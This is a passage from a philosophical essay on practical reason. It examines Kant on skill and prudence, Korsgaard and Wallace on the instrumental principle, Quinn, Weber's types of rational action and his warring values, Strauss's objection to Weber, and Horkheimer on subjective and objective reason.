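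A doctor can use a table of the heart's responses to different doses of foxglove to find how much will steady it, and a murderer can use the same table to find how much will stop it. Socrates had said something similar about the doctor who harms patients deliberately, and Aristotle about cleverness, but Kant also criticizes how parents educate their children. Because parents do not know what ends their children will have in life, they have them learn many skills. Kant says they are so concerned with this that they commonly neglect to correct their children's judgement about which ends are worth having. He evidently thinks that people can judge ends well or badly, and that learning skills does not teach them to judge them well.

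In *Digital Technology*, Nagl (2022) compares computer algorithms to Kant's rules of skill, which he identifies with what Horkheimer and Adorno called instrumental reason. On his view, algorithms carry out these rules mechanically, while human practical reason also involves judging whether the end is good. The comparison fits a program that calculates doses. To extend it to everything a machine could do, Nagl would have to show that no machine could assess ends, which does not follow from Kant's definition of a rule of skill.

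### Why prudence is a kind of skill

Kant thinks that every human being has one end by nature, happiness. He defines prudence, in the narrowest sense, as skill in choosing the means to one's own greatest well-being. In a footnote he distinguishes two senses of the word. Worldly prudence is skill in influencing other people to use them for one's own aims, and private prudence is the insight to combine all these aims into something of lasting benefit to oneself. If a salesman is very good at persuading people but has used this skill to enter three partnerships that make him miserable, he has only worldly prudence, and Kant would call him clever and sly but on the whole imprudent.

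Prudence can give only counsels, because nobody can say exactly what happiness consists in. Wealth may bring a man worry, envy and harassment, knowledge may only show him evils he cannot avoid, and a long life may turn out to be a long misery. Good health may lead him into excesses that physical discomfort would have prevented. Kant concludes that only an omniscient being could know for certain what will make someone happy. Everyone else has to rely on advice about diet, thrift, politeness and restraint, which experience shows to promote well-being on average.

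In the *Groundwork*, Kant called imperatives of skill "problematic", because they concern ends that a person may or may not have, and treated prudence as a separate kind. He changed his mind in the First Introduction to the *Critique of the Power of Judgment*, which he left out of the book published in 1790. There he says that "problematic imperative" is a contradictory expression and that he should have called these imperatives "technical". He also counts the rules of prudence among them, because prudence is the skill of using free human beings, and even one's own dispositions and inclinations, for one's purposes. For example, a man manages his own inclination to stay in bed by putting his alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom.

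Kant still thinks prudence deserves its own name, because happiness is not an optional end and a prudent person has to work out what it consists in, whereas other technical rules take the end as known. This resembles Wiggins's account of deliberation, in which a father works out what being a good parent means. But for Kant, working out what one's own happiness consists in is still a technical matter, and a selfish person may be very good at it. Aristotle's practical wisdom combined good judgement about one's own life with good character. Kant separates the two, and the important boundary in his theory is between morality on one side and prudence and other technical skills on the other.

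### The scoundrel and the nation of devils

The *Groundwork* begins its main argument by claiming that nothing is good without limitation except a good will. Kant says that understanding, wit and judgement are good in many respects but can become extremely evil in someone whose will is not good. He says the same of self-control and calm reflection, which ancient philosophers praised unconditionally. A scoundrel's coolness makes him "far more dangerous" and more abominable in our eyes than he would be without it.

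One burglar panics and hits a householder. Another spends a week working out which blow will make the least noise. Most people will think worse of the second, even if the injuries are the same. So Kant thinks intelligence can make a bad person worse, and is not just a neutral tool. This is compatible with the separability claim, because the second burglar's coolness makes him worse only if it is real and not some hidden confusion.

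Kant makes a similar point about whole societies in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). Some had objected that only angels could maintain a republic, because human beings are too selfish. Kant replies that even a nation of devils could solve the problem of establishing a state, "if only they possess understanding". They all need laws to survive, but each is secretly inclined to make an exception of himself. They have to design a constitution under which their selfish intentions check each other, so that in public they behave as though they had no such intentions.

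Suppose twelve selfish people share a well that will run dry if they take more than two buckets each per day. Each wants the others to respect the limit but would willingly break it himself at night. They could put two locks on the well and give the keys to members of rival families, neither of whom would let the other exceed the limit. The well would then last, even though everyone was as selfish as before. In Kant's terms, this arrangement can force a person to be a good citizen without making him a morally good human being.

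Geismann (1996), in *World Peace*, explains why Kant can set morality aside here. Kant's theory of law concerns only outward actions, by which one person's freedom can get in the way of another's. Geismann stresses that people would come into conflict even if they did not act from selfish inclinations. Two generous neighbours might want the same empty field, one for a hospital and the other for a school, and would need a law to settle who may use it. So the devils can have a just constitution without moral reason, as long as they see that laws are in their interest and work out how to make each other obey.

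The accountant shows how hard this is, because he beat the auditors his employer used to check people like him. A nation of devils would have to rely on other devils to detect its cleverest members. Kant admits that founding a state is difficult, but he thinks that existing states, though imperfect, already come close to what justice requires in outward conduct. Even if he is too optimistic about this, he plainly allows that beings without any good will could do a great deal of sophisticated reasoning together.

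### A rational being without morality

The scoundrel presumably knows that he is doing wrong. Kant goes further in a footnote to *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), which Korsgaard (2024) quotes in *How We Can Be Free*. He imagines that "the most rational being of this world" might reason superbly about what would give it the greatest sum of satisfaction, and how to get it, without even suspecting that the moral law exists. Kant adds that if the law were not already within us, no amount of subtle reasoning would produce it.

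This is hard to reconcile with another of Kant's central claims. In the *Groundwork*, he says that reason can be practical by itself, meaning that it can move people to act without help from any desire. If morality comes from reason alone, the most rational being of all ought to be the first to discover it.

Both claims can be true if they concern different questions. In the footnote, Kant says that, as far as we can see, it does not follow from the mere fact that a being can reason that its reason can determine its choices by itself. The claim that pure reason is practical concerns what human reason can in fact do. Similarly, swallows can fly, although this does not follow from their having wings, since penguins have wings and cannot fly.

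Kant still has to show that reason alone can move human beings to act. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he imagines a man whose prince orders him, on pain of death, to give false evidence against an honest person. The man may not dare to say that he would refuse, but Kant thinks he will admit at once that he could, because he knows that he ought to. Kant calls our awareness of the moral law a "fact of reason" and says it needs no further proof. Someone who agrees with Hume will reply that sympathy or shame could also make a man refuse, and Kant has already conceded that no example can rule out a hidden motive. The example therefore shows what people believe about themselves, but it is weak evidence that reason alone can move them.

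The *Groundwork* raises a further difficulty. It says that the moral law must hold for all rational beings, not only for humans, so the being in the footnote would be under a law that it could never discover. The best solution is probably that Kant uses "rational" in two senses. In the *Groundwork*, a rational being has a will, and Kant comes to identify a free will with one that can act on principle independently of its desires. The being in the footnote is rational only in that it is excellent at working out what will satisfy it. Kant fully accepts the separability claim for this thinner sense of "rational", but he accepts the inclusion claim for the thicker sense, because the practical reason that humans actually have includes the moral law.

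The accountant is therefore not an example of the being in the footnote. As Korsgaard explains, Kant holds in the *Religion* that everyone has both a principle of morality and a principle of self-love. A good person makes morality the condition of self-love, and an evil person reverses the order. The accountant is willing to be honest as long as he can keep his luxuries. A better match for the being in the footnote would be the kind of psychopath Levy describes, who knows only what other people call wrong.

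### Korsgaard's argument that means need ends

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher who has built on Kant's ethics, thinks he should never have written the footnote. In her view, nobody could be subject to the principle that we must take the means to our ends without being subject to other principles of reason. Followers of Hume often accept only this instrumental principle, so if she is right, their position is unstable.

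Kant thought that the instrumental principle needed little discussion. He says that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means in his power, insofar as reason decides what he does. For example, a student may have to draw two arcs from a line's endpoints to divide it in half. He needs geometry to discover this, but if he knows it and fully wills to divide the line, he also wills to draw the arcs, because willing a result, unlike merely wishing for it, is setting oneself to bring it about.

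Korsgaard's *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, asks why anyone is *required* to take the means. She rejects the answer that it is simply a truth that we ought to, since this doesn't explain how the truth could move us. She also rejects the answer that our desires are enough. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. A principle can guide people only if they are able to violate it.
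2. If a person's end were whatever she most wants at the time, she could not violate the instrumental principle, because whatever she did would show what her end was.
3. So having an end must involve committing herself to it, in a way that can survive contrary desires.
4. To commit herself to an end, she must regard it as something she has reason to pursue.
5. She can have such a reason only if there are principles that direct people to adopt certain ends.
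6. So there is no requirement to take the means to our ends unless there are also requirements about which ends to have.

Step 2 is a good objection to a crude version of Hume's view. Suppose a woman says she is going to cross a mountain range in June and must train every morning to be fit enough, but every morning she stays in bed. If her end is whatever moves her most, then her end was to stay in bed, and she achieved it. We can say she is failing at something only if we say she is committed to the crossing even while she wants to sleep.

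In her later paper, Korsgaard adds that a reason for an end can exist without any desire. If people have a duty to look after their health, a man has a reason to exercise even if he does not care whether he is healthy. If he has no reason to will an end, he has no reason to take the means to it. She also points out that the instrumental principle, "take the means to your ends", is not itself hypothetical. It applies to every rational being, whatever their ends are, whereas "if you will to be healthy, you ought to exercise" depends on an end. Kant thought that only the moral command needed a special defence, because he thought hypothetical imperatives got their force from desire. Korsgaard thinks both kinds of imperative rest on what it is to act. Following the instrumental principle makes a person's actions effective, and following principles she has chosen for herself makes her actions her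 own.

Even if all this is right, it does not yet establish morality. Step 6 establishes only that there must be some requirements about ends. "Everyone ought to pursue their own lasting happiness" would be enough, and the accountant could accept that. Korsgaard acknowledges that Kant still had to prove that the principles people ought to choose for themselves are ones they would accept as laws for anyone in their circumstances. Without this proof, the argument may refute people who think there are no rational requirements about ends, but it does not refute an intelligent egoist.

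### Coherence without endorsement

Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, agrees with Korsgaard that intending an end is more than wanting it, but denies that the person must think the end worth pursuing. His example is someone who decides, against his better judgement, to buy a bottle of rum at midnight and tracks down the one shop in town still selling it. This person still shows practical intelligence, and if he intended to buy the rum but made no attempt to find a shop, he would be irrational in the way the instrumental principle describes. Wallace calls this ability cleverness, a word he adapts from Aristotle and uses only for skill in pursuing an end that the agent himself thinks bad.

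If Wallace is right, step 4 is false, because people can commit to ends that they do not endorse. Korsgaard argues that unless an agent acts on a general principle, we cannot distinguish his choosing something from a desire pushing him into it. On her view, it must be possible for him to fail to do what he has chosen. Wallace accepts that the agent needs a plan general enough for him to fail to carry it out, but sees no reason why the agent must also approve of it. The man looking for rum has such a plan, since he could walk to the wrong street or lose his nerve outside the shop.

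Wallace also explains how the principle can apply to a bad end without giving anyone a reason to pursue it. He borrows an idea about beliefs from John Broome. If a woman believes that the bakery is open, and that if it is open her brother is at work, consistency requires her to believe that he is at work or to give up one of the other beliefs. It does not follow that she ought to believe he is at work, because she may have had no good grounds for thinking the bakery was open, in which case she should drop that belief.

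The instrumental principle works in the same way. The accountant intends to empty the pension fund and believes he can do so only by forging an invoice. He can make his attitudes coherent by intending to forge it or by abandoning the theft. The principle forbids only the combination of intending the theft, believing that it requires the forgery, and not intending the forgery. Korsgaard may therefore be right that he has no reason to take the means if he has no reason to pursue the end, but the principle does not imply that he has a reason to forge anything.

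To explain why this kind of incoherence is irrational, Broome suggests that someone who intends to do something is set on making a proposition true, so logic applies to intentions much as it applies to beliefs. Wallace points out a problem. To reach his eleven o'clock class on time, he must leave by car before half past ten, and he must also crush the acorns lying in the street. He ought to intend to leave, but it would be odd to say that he ought to intend to crush the acorns. Broome can reply that crushing them is a consequence of the journey and not a means to it, but he then has to explain the difference.

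Wallace's own explanation assumes that people who intend to do something must believe that they can do it. The man in the burning hotel intends to survive, so he believes that he can. He also believes that he can survive only if he intends to go through the window, and he is aware that he does not intend to. These beliefs cannot all be true. This lets someone sympathetic to Hume explain why failing to take the means is contrary to reason even though no end ever is. The fault lies in the man's beliefs, which is where Hume thought all faults of reason must lie.

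This explanation may not cover every case. A woman might wrongly think that she has decided to book the only boat to an island, when in fact she keeps putting it off. Her beliefs are consistent, but she does not intend the means to her end. The explanation also concerns only whether people intend the means, not whether they choose good ones. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, a defence of Kant's account of hypothetical imperatives, treats the question of which means will work as a theoretical one, about what is the case. This matches Kant's remarks about the student, who needs geometry to learn about the arcs.

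Other philosophers doubt that there is an instrumental norm. *Against All Reason?* argues that a genuine norm must be one that people can violate but can reasonably be expected to follow. Some interpretations of the instrumental norm meet the first condition and others meet the second, but none meets both. If so, Korsgaard cannot use the norm to show that reason makes demands that do not depend on desire. Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, discusses Joseph Raz's charge that instrumental rationality is a myth, and wider doubts about whether people have any reason to be coherent. These sceptics have to explain what has gone wrong with the man on the windowsill. They can say that he has excellent reasons to jump, since his life is at stake, but this does not explain what is wrong with someone who bungles a worthless project.

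Wallace's reply probably shows that the instrumental principle can stand alone, at least in the sense that someone could satisfy it completely while having no good ends. It does not show that the principle is the whole of practical reason. The principle that we should not hold contradictory beliefs can stand alone too, but nobody infers from this that evidence is irrelevant to rational belief.

### Quinn on the authority of reason

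Kant gave another argument that finding means to happiness cannot be the main purpose of reason. He assumes that nature gives living things whatever best suits each purpose. If nature's purpose were our happiness, instinct would have served it much better than reason, and people who devote their reason to enjoying life often end up less content than those who do not. He concludes that reason must have a different purpose, which is to produce a good will. Few people would now accept his assumption about nature, since natural selection often produces organs that are only good enough and does not aim at anyone's happiness.

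The American philosopher Warren Quinn reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to nature's purposes. Quinn (1992), in *Rationality and the Human Good*, distinguishes reason, which is a faculty, from rationality, which is the excellence of that faculty. He is arguing against a view that he calls neo-Humean. On this view, the goal of practical reason is to satisfy a person's desires as fully as possible, after correcting for misinformation and wishful thinking. Reason can criticise a basic desire only because it conflicts with other desires. Quinn calls the view neo-Humean because he reads Hume himself as a sceptic about practical reason. Quinn's argument is roughly this:

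1. Practical reason is the part of reason that tells people what to do and how to live, and practical rationality is its excellence.
2. This excellence has more authority over how to live than any other practical excellence.
3. On the neo-Humean view, practical rationality serves shameful desires as readily as decent ones.
4. An excellence that is indifferent to whether an end is shameful could not have this kind of authority.
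5. So what neo-Humeans call practical rationality is not the chief excellence of practical reason.

One of Quinn's examples, taken from Philippa Foot, is Gustav Wagner, the deputy commander of a Nazi death camp. Wagner escaped to Brazil after the war, and when he was arrested at 68, he said that whatever happened next, he would not be "the real loser". He had thoroughly enjoyed Brazil and did not think about the past. If he had satisfied his desires as fully as anyone could, a neo-Humean would have to say that he did supremely well by the standard that matters most in deciding how to live. Quinn thinks this leaves no reason to regard that standard as the one that matters most.

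He also suggests that many people will agree that stealing a car and enjoying it cannot make a life more worth living, because the theft is shameful. He grants that the case is harder when someone does a shameful thing to stay alive and then has many good years. Here he is closer to Aristotle than to Kant, because he thinks wrongdoing can spoil the benefit itself. Kant allows that a scoundrel may be perfectly happy and says only that the scoundrel does not deserve to be.

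A neo-Humean could give up step 2 and say that rationality is one excellence among several, like courage or a good memory. Vogler holds roughly this view when she argues that the accountant need not make any mistake in practical reasoning. This is consistent, but calling an action rational would then do little to recommend it, since a judge could agree that the accountant's theft was perfectly rational and still sentence him.

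Some neo-Humeans are unlikely to accept such a modest role for their theory. As Quinn notes, the statistician Leonard Savage asked readers to judge his rules of rational choice by whether they would try to follow them. But Savage's readers may be decent people who would use the rules for decent ends. That would give them a good reason to adopt the rules, but the reason would not apply to Wagner.

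Hume's followers have a better reply to step 4. They can agree that something other than skill with means ought to govern how people live, but say that it is feeling. People who hear about Wagner are horrified, and their horror may be all the authority anyone needs to condemn him. Quinn's argument shows that skill in satisfying desires is not the most important practical excellence. To show that the most important one belongs to *reason*, he also has to explain how reason could recognise that an end is shameful, and why someone who felt no horror would be making a mistake.

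## Weber on rational action and the conflict of ultimate values

Quinn still had to explain how reason could recognise that an end is shameful. The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) thought no such explanation was possible for a person's most basic values. But he also thought people could act on those values rationally, in a sense he tried to define, and he gave reasoning a larger role in dealing with them than Hume had.

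### Four types of action

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the English translation of the first part of *Economy and Society*, Weber distinguishes four types of action by what guides the person acting. People act in an instrumentally rational way when they use their expectations about things and other people to reach ends they have chosen. They act in a value-rational way when they believe a kind of conduct is worthwhile in itself, whatever its prospects of success. Affectual action comes from emotion, and traditional action from long habit.

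Weber distinguishes four types of action. A man who sells his house because he expects prices to fall is acting instrumentally. If he refuses to sell his family's house to a casino at any price because he thinks it would dishonour his parents, he is acting value-rationally. If he throws a brick at the casino's agent in anger, his action is affectual, and if he still puts his bins out every Thursday out of habit, although the collection has moved to Fridays, it is traditional. Weber thinks that most real actions mix these types. Value-rational and affectual actions are both done for their own sake rather than for a further result, but the value-rational person has consciously worked out what she values and plans her conduct accordingly.

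Weber's instrumental type is broader than the skill of finding means to a given end. The person also weighs the side effects of each means and the relative importance of different ends. Weintraub (2005), in *Weber on social action, rationality, & political ethics*, therefore contrasts someone acting instrumentally, who trades several ends off against each other, with someone acting value-rationally, who serves a single absolute end, or very few, and does no such weighing. Talcott Parsons, who edited the 1947 translation, draws the same contrast but warns that later in the book Weber uses the instrumental term mainly for choosing means.

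### A pacifist facing invasion

Suppose the prime minister of a small country is a pacifist, and a larger neighbour is about to invade. Her advisers say that if the army fights, the country has a 70 per cent chance of staying independent, and about 20,000 people will die. If the citizens resist without weapons, by striking and refusing to work for the occupiers, the chance is 30 per cent and about 2,000 will die. If she surrenders, the country will lose its independence but almost nobody will die.

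To decide instrumentally, she has to compare independence with lives. Compared with unarmed resistance, fighting raises the chance of independence by 40 percentage points and leads to 18,000 more deaths. If she values a chance of independence in proportion to its size, she should fight only if she would accept at least 45,000 deaths to make independence certain (18,000 divided by 0.4). By the same reasoning, she should surrender if she would accept fewer than about 6,700, and choose unarmed resistance for any number in between. She can calculate these thresholds from her advisers' forecasts, but not how many deaths she should accept. Weber says that people may settle such comparisons by their values, in which case only their choice of means is instrumental, or they may treat their ends simply as wants and rank them by urgency.

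If she decides value-rationally, she will refuse to order anyone to kill, and the thresholds will not matter. Jon Elster, in *The Cambridge Companion to Weber* (Turner, 2000), represents this attitude with what economists call lexicographic preferences, which rank options the way a dictionary orders words. Every word beginning with "a" comes before every word beginning with "b", whatever letters follow, and she likewise prefers any option without ordered killing to any option with it. She can still use the forecasts to choose between surrender and unarmed resistance, and she may organise the strikes brilliantly. Elster adds that a value-rational person may be fully aware of the bad consequences of her choice, whereas an enraged person may not notice them at all.

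Weber says that value-rational action is always irrational from the instrumental point of view, and more so the more absolute the value is. He does not mean that the prime minister is wrong. From her own point of view, the mistake would be to weigh killing against its benefits at all.

### Conviction and responsibility

In *Politics as a Vocation*, a 1919 lecture to students in Munich, Weber describes two ethical attitudes that politicians can take. Someone who follows the ethics of conviction (translated as the "ethic of ultimate ends") does what is right and leaves the results to God, while someone who follows the ethics of responsibility answers for the foreseeable results of her actions.

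Suppose the prime minister refuses to fight and the invaders shoot two hundred teachers. The invaders alone are to blame under the ethics of conviction, but under the ethics of responsibility she must count the shootings among the results of her decision if she could have foreseen them. Weber says a politician has to resist evil by force or share responsibility for its victory. The prime minister also has to allow for people's ordinary failings, so she can't base her policy on the hope that the invaders will feel ashamed.

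Weber's historical example is the Quakers of Pennsylvania, who tried to run a colony without using force against outsiders. He calls it tragic that they could not take up arms when the War of Independence broke out, even though he thinks it was fought for their own ideals. A Quaker might answer that people who give up non-violence when a war is worth fighting never really believed in it.

The ethics of responsibility is more than instrumental reason. A politician needs values by which to judge the results of her actions, and Weber thinks she also needs a cause. He says the work of someone who only wants power "leads nowhere and is senseless". A politician might also treat answering for the results as an absolute duty. The two ethics therefore don't correspond exactly to the two rational types of action.

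Weber holds that nobody can prove that a person should follow one of these ethics over the other, or show in general when a good end justifies dangerous means. But he suspects that nine out of ten politicians who talk of pure conviction are windbags, and notes that people who preach love against violence often end up calling for one last violent act to abolish violence. The person he most admires feels responsible for the consequences but at some point says, "Here I stand; I can do no other." He concludes that the two ethics complement each other. For example, the prime minister might order the army to fight and accept thousands of deaths, but refuse to let it torture prisoners, even if her generals say that this would save the capital.

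### What reasoning can do about values

In his lecture *Science as a Vocation*, Weber agrees with Tolstoy that science does not show people how to live, but he thinks scholars can still help them decide. They can tell a prime minister, for example, what means her end requires and what side effects to expect. If she finds the only effective means unacceptable, she has to choose between the means and the end. Scholars can also show her which ultimate positions her policy is consistent with.

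Weber elsewhere describes this last task in more detail. A scholar starts from someone's judgements about particular cases, works back to the axioms behind them, and deduces what else those axioms imply. This may reveal a conflict with another axiom that the person had not considered. Weber thinks people are often wrong about their own values as well as their opponents'.

For example, the prime minister may say that all killing is wrong, although she has never objected to armed police. Perhaps she really believes that nobody should kill people who are only obeying orders, which would protect conscripts but not an armed robber. Or perhaps she believes that there should be as little killing as possible. If she then learned that the invaders meant to kill 100,000 people after winning, she would probably have to fight. If she still could not bring herself to fight, she would have discovered that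 minimizing killing was not her real axiom either. Such an inquiry could change her policy completely. Weber says that a teacher who helps someone with it is serving "moral" forces.

Weber gives reasoning a larger role than Hume did, because he thinks it can show people that their values are inconsistent or commit them to things they can't accept. But the embezzling accountant would still pass every test that Weber thinks reasoning can provide, as long as he believes that everyone may take whatever they can get away with and doesn't complain when someone steals his yacht.

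### The warring gods

Weber's argument that reasoning can go no further is spread over several works. It runs roughly like this:

1. Observation and logic can establish what is the case, what would happen if someone acted in a certain way, and what follows from what.
2. No conclusion about what ought to be the case follows from these alone.
3. So any argument for a value has to assume some other value.
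4. An ultimate value does not rest on any other, so nobody can prove it.
5. Ultimate values make incompatible demands, and no higher standard can settle the conflict.
6. So people have to choose between them, and reasoning cannot determine the choice.

Weber supports step 5 mainly with examples. The Sermon on the Mount tells people not to resist evil, while another ideal of dignity requires them to resist it so that they do not share the blame. He says that one of these is God and the other the devil, and that each individual has to decide which is which. He does not see how anyone could decide "scientifically" between French and German culture. Justice is also ambiguous, since some people think society owes most to those who achieve most, and others think talented people should not use their talents for their own benefit. He adds that a compromise is no easier to prove than either extreme.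 He compares such values to the gods of the ancient Greeks, who sacrificed sometimes to Aphrodite and sometimes to Apollo, and says these gods are still at war.

Weber does not infer any of this from disagreement alone. He points out that people may agree more readily about whether someone is a scoundrel than experts do about how to read a damaged inscription.

Weber's image of warring gods combines three claims. The weakest is that values conflict, so people sometimes cannot honour them all. A doctor who misses her daughter's birthday dinner to treat a heart attack faces such a conflict, but she knows which matters more. A stronger claim is that nobody can rank ultimate values. Someone choosing between life as a monk and life as a father may find that neither is better and that they aren't equally good. Even so, he has reasons in favour of each, and very good reasons against becoming a blackmailer.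 The strongest is that reasoning has no bearing on the choice of an ultimate value.

Only the strongest claim would answer the charge that the accountant reasons badly about his end. The example of French and German culture does not support that claim, because both cultures are plainly worth having. Even if nobody can rank two good things, people may still be able to rank a good thing above a bad one.

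The strongest claim therefore depends on steps 1 to 4. Many philosophers accept step 2, but step 4 says only that nobody can prove an ultimate value, and people may have good reason to believe things they cannot prove. Weber himself says that all scientific work presupposes the rules of logic, yet he does not treat those rules as a matter of personal choice. He could reply that people can still argue if they reject the Sermon on the Mount, but not if they reject logic. This difference is real, but relying on it concedes that lack of proof alone does not make something a matter of choice.

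Aristotle thought that people come to see the starting points of practical reasoning through experience and good character. To rule this out, Weber would have to show that logic and empirical science are the only kinds of reasoning. Jürgen Habermas later answered Weber by arguing that people can also test norms by giving each other reasons.

### Strauss's objection

Leo Strauss, a German-born political philosopher, made the best-known attack on Weber's view in *Natural Right and History* (1953), based on lectures he gave at the University of Chicago in 1949. He argues that Weber's view leads to nihilism. If reason cannot judge between ultimate values, then by the standard of reason the most evil or insane preference is as legitimate as any other. Weber's demands that people choose with open eyes and take responsibility for the results also express values, so on his own account someone who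 prefers to drift through life is not making a mistake.

Weber accepts a good deal of this. He says that even the worth of science is a value judgement, which he affirms through his own work but cannot prove. He is a nihilist in the sense that he thinks reason cannot condemn any ultimate end, but he does not think that nothing is worth caring about, since he believes people should devote themselves passionately to a cause. His conclusion is alarming, but Strauss himself warns that a view is not refuted just because Hitler happened to share it. To show that Weber is wrong, Strauss needs an independent reason to think that people can know which values are right.

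His other main objection might provide one. Strauss imagines a social scientist who describes everything that happened in a concentration camp, including the guards' motives, but is not allowed to mention cruelty. Readers would realise that he was deliberately leaving out something he knew. Strauss also points out that Weber broke his own rule, because his historical works are full of praise and blame. According to *Leo Strauss's Confrontation with Max Weber* (2009), Strauss thought that the distinction between facts and values was inadequate, and that this made it necessary to reconsider Weber's denial that people can know which values are valid.

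The American philosopher Ernest Nagel defended the distinction. Schliesser explains in *Ernest Nagel & Felix Oppenheim Respond to Leo Strauss* that Nagel's reply became the foundation of Oppenheim's political philosophy. Nagel separates judging how far something meets a standard from approving or disapproving of it. A vet who says that a dog is anaemic applies a standard for healthy blood, but she need not be sorry about the result. A historian can call a bishop lax by the standards of his own church without sharing those standards.

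This reply works well for "lax" but less well for "cruel", which may have no neutral equivalent if Williams is right about thick concepts. Even on his account, though, observers need only imagine the concern behind the word, without sharing it. Weber agrees that sociologists need such understanding, and says that "one need not have been Caesar in order to understand Caesar." A camp guard who admired cruelty might recognise it as accurately as his victims did.

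Strauss is probably right that historians would miss a great deal without evaluative concepts, and that Weber relied on them more than his principles allowed. But it does not follow that reason can show cruelty to be wrong. To reach that conclusion, Strauss would need something like McDowell's view that anyone who fully understands a person's suffering sees it as a reason to stop the cruelty.

Critics on the left attacked Weber too. Max Horkheimer complained in *Eclipse of Reason* (1947) that Weber recognised no form of rationality by which people could distinguish one end from another. *Science as a Vocation, Philosophy as a Religion* (Hunter 2018) describes how German sociologists met in Heidelberg in 1964 to celebrate the centenary of Weber's birth, and how some of them rejected his ideal of value-free scholarship there. Alasdair MacIntyre later connected Weber's view of values with the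 authority of modern managers, who claim to be experts only in means.

### Value-rationality and practical wisdom

Acting value-rationally is not enough to make a merely clever person practically wise. People who act value-rationally do some things for their own sake, as Aristotle's practically wise person does, rather than treating everything as a means. But Weber says that they may serve any cause, "no matter in what it consists". Suppose the commandant of a death camp could escape but stays to defend the camp, knowing that he will die, because he thinks it his sacred duty. His action is as value-rational as a pacifist's refusal to fight. Aristotle would deny that he is practically wise, because his view of how to live is false. Kant would add that feeling bound by a command is not enough, and that the commandant should ask whether everyone could act on his principle.

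Weber deliberately leaves out such tests because he wants to explain why people act as they do, and this requires knowing what they believe, not whether they are right. His approach is sensible in sociology, but it is not an argument against Aristotle.

Reasoning can still challenge the commandant's factual beliefs. Elster criticises Weber for not asking whether the beliefs behind an action are themselves rational. Elster's example is someone who tries to kill an enemy by sticking a pin through a doll, which makes sense only if one accepts an absurd belief. Murderous causes often rest on equally bad beliefs, such as theories about racial conspiracies, and Weber thought a teacher's main task was to make students face inconvenient facts. If the commandant gave up all his false factual beliefs but kept his cause, Weber could only point out what it would require him to sacrifice and whether it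 was consistent with his other values.

Weber's mature politician resembles the practically wise person more closely. Besides passion and responsibility, Weber says, a politician needs a sense of proportion, the ability to take in the facts calmly and from some distance. She also has to judge where to take her stand, and neither Weber nor Aristotle gives her a rule for that. Suppose the invaders offer peace in exchange for four hundred refugees. Two prime ministers have the same forecasts and are equally calm and conscientious, but one hands the refugees over and the other refuses. Weber could say only that they serve different gods, meaning different ultimate values, while Aristotle would ask which of them was right.

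## Horkheimer on subjective and objective reason

Aristotle would ask which of the two prime ministers was right about the refugees. Max Horkheimer thought that most of his contemporaries had stopped asking this kind of question. They would still argue over which decision was more likely to keep the peace, but they would treat the choice between peace and the refugees as a matter of preference. Horkheimer directed the Institute of Social Research in Frankfurt, the home of the Frankfurt School, until the Nazis closed it in 1933. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer*, he based *Eclipse of Reason* on lectures he gave in exile at Columbia University in 1944.

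### Two concepts of reason

Horkheimer begins the book by imagining an ordinary man who is asked what reason is. After some embarrassment, the man would answer that reasonable things are useful, and that a reasonable man can decide what is useful to him. Horkheimer calls this subjective reason. It is the ability to classify, infer and deduce, whatever the subject matter, and ultimately to "calculate probabilities and thereby to coordinate the right means with a given end".

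Objective reason is an order in reality itself, in nature, institutions and the relations between people, and people can judge their purposes by it. Horkheimer finds this concept in Plato, Aristotle, the medieval scholastics and the German idealists. In their systems, every being and every human aim has its place, and a person's life is reasonable to the extent that it fits the whole.

Suppose the owner of a textile mill is deciding whether to run it overnight. Using what Horkheimer calls subjective reason, the owner can estimate how much the extra cloth will sell for, how many accidents tired workers will have, and whether they will strike. A believer in objective reason would also ask what work is for. If people work in order to keep a household, bring up children and have some time to think, then a mill whose workers never see their children awake is unreasonable, even if it makes the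 whole town richer.

Horkheimer says that philosophers who believed in objective reason always accepted subjective reason too, as a "partial, limited expression" of something wider. Plato even tried to prove in the *Republic* that a person who lives by objective reason will also be successful and happy. Horkheimer adds that both aspects of reason were present from the outset, and that the Greek word for reason, *logos*, comes from a verb meaning "to say" and so referred to a faculty that speakers have. He objects to the belief that reason consists only of calculation, not to calculation itself.

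Horkheimer's account of subjective reason seems to conflate two views. One is Hume's view that reason takes ends as given. The other is that people can assess ends, but only by asking whether those ends serve their own self-preservation or their community's. The two views conflict in the case of a woman who drowns while trying to save a stranger's child. Hume would find nothing contrary to reason in what she wanted, but someone who judges every end by self-preservation would have to call her foolish.

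### How reason became formal

Horkheimer explains the change historically. Early thinkers used their subjective faculty of thought to attack superstition. To show that the myths were inventions, they needed concepts they considered adequate, so each attack on a false order produced a new order. Plato, for example, turned the Pythagorean theory of numbers, which came from myths about the stars, into his theory of eternal ideas. Later critics treated Plato's ideas as inventions, just as he had treated Homer's gods. In the end, thinkers either could not conceive of an objective order at all or dismissed it as a delusion.

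In *Reason Against Itself*, a lecture he gave to American philosophers in December 1946, Horkheimer takes Voltaire as an example. Voltaire hoped that physics would end superstition, and he accepted John Locke's theory of knowledge, which leaves no room for inborn ideas. But he also believed that God has given everyone a universal principle of reason, much as he has given birds feathers, and that this principle shows itself in justice and pity. Horkheimer thinks these beliefs conflict, because the methods that got rid of demons will get rid of inborn moral principles too.

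Horkheimer uses the "formalization" of reason to mean that basic concepts lose their content and survive as shells. For instance, a judge can still deduce what counts as just under a statute, but if she asks whether the statute itself is just, her colleagues will say that's not a question for reason. People still pursue justice and freedom, and constitutions still mention them. But Horkheimer thinks that calling them better in themselves than injustice and oppression has come to sound as meaningless as saying that "an egg is better than milk".

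Once reason has no content of its own, people can use it for any purpose, and Horkheimer says it has become an instrument. He blames positivists for stressing its form and pragmatists for stressing its usefulness. Concepts become labour-saving devices, as in mathematics, where people can do a long calculation by manipulating symbols without thinking about what each one means. Horkheimer grants that industry needs this but fears people will come to do all their thinking that way. In the lecture, he adds that scholars who protest against the use of their discoveries now speak only as citizens, because nobody regards the protest as part of their science.

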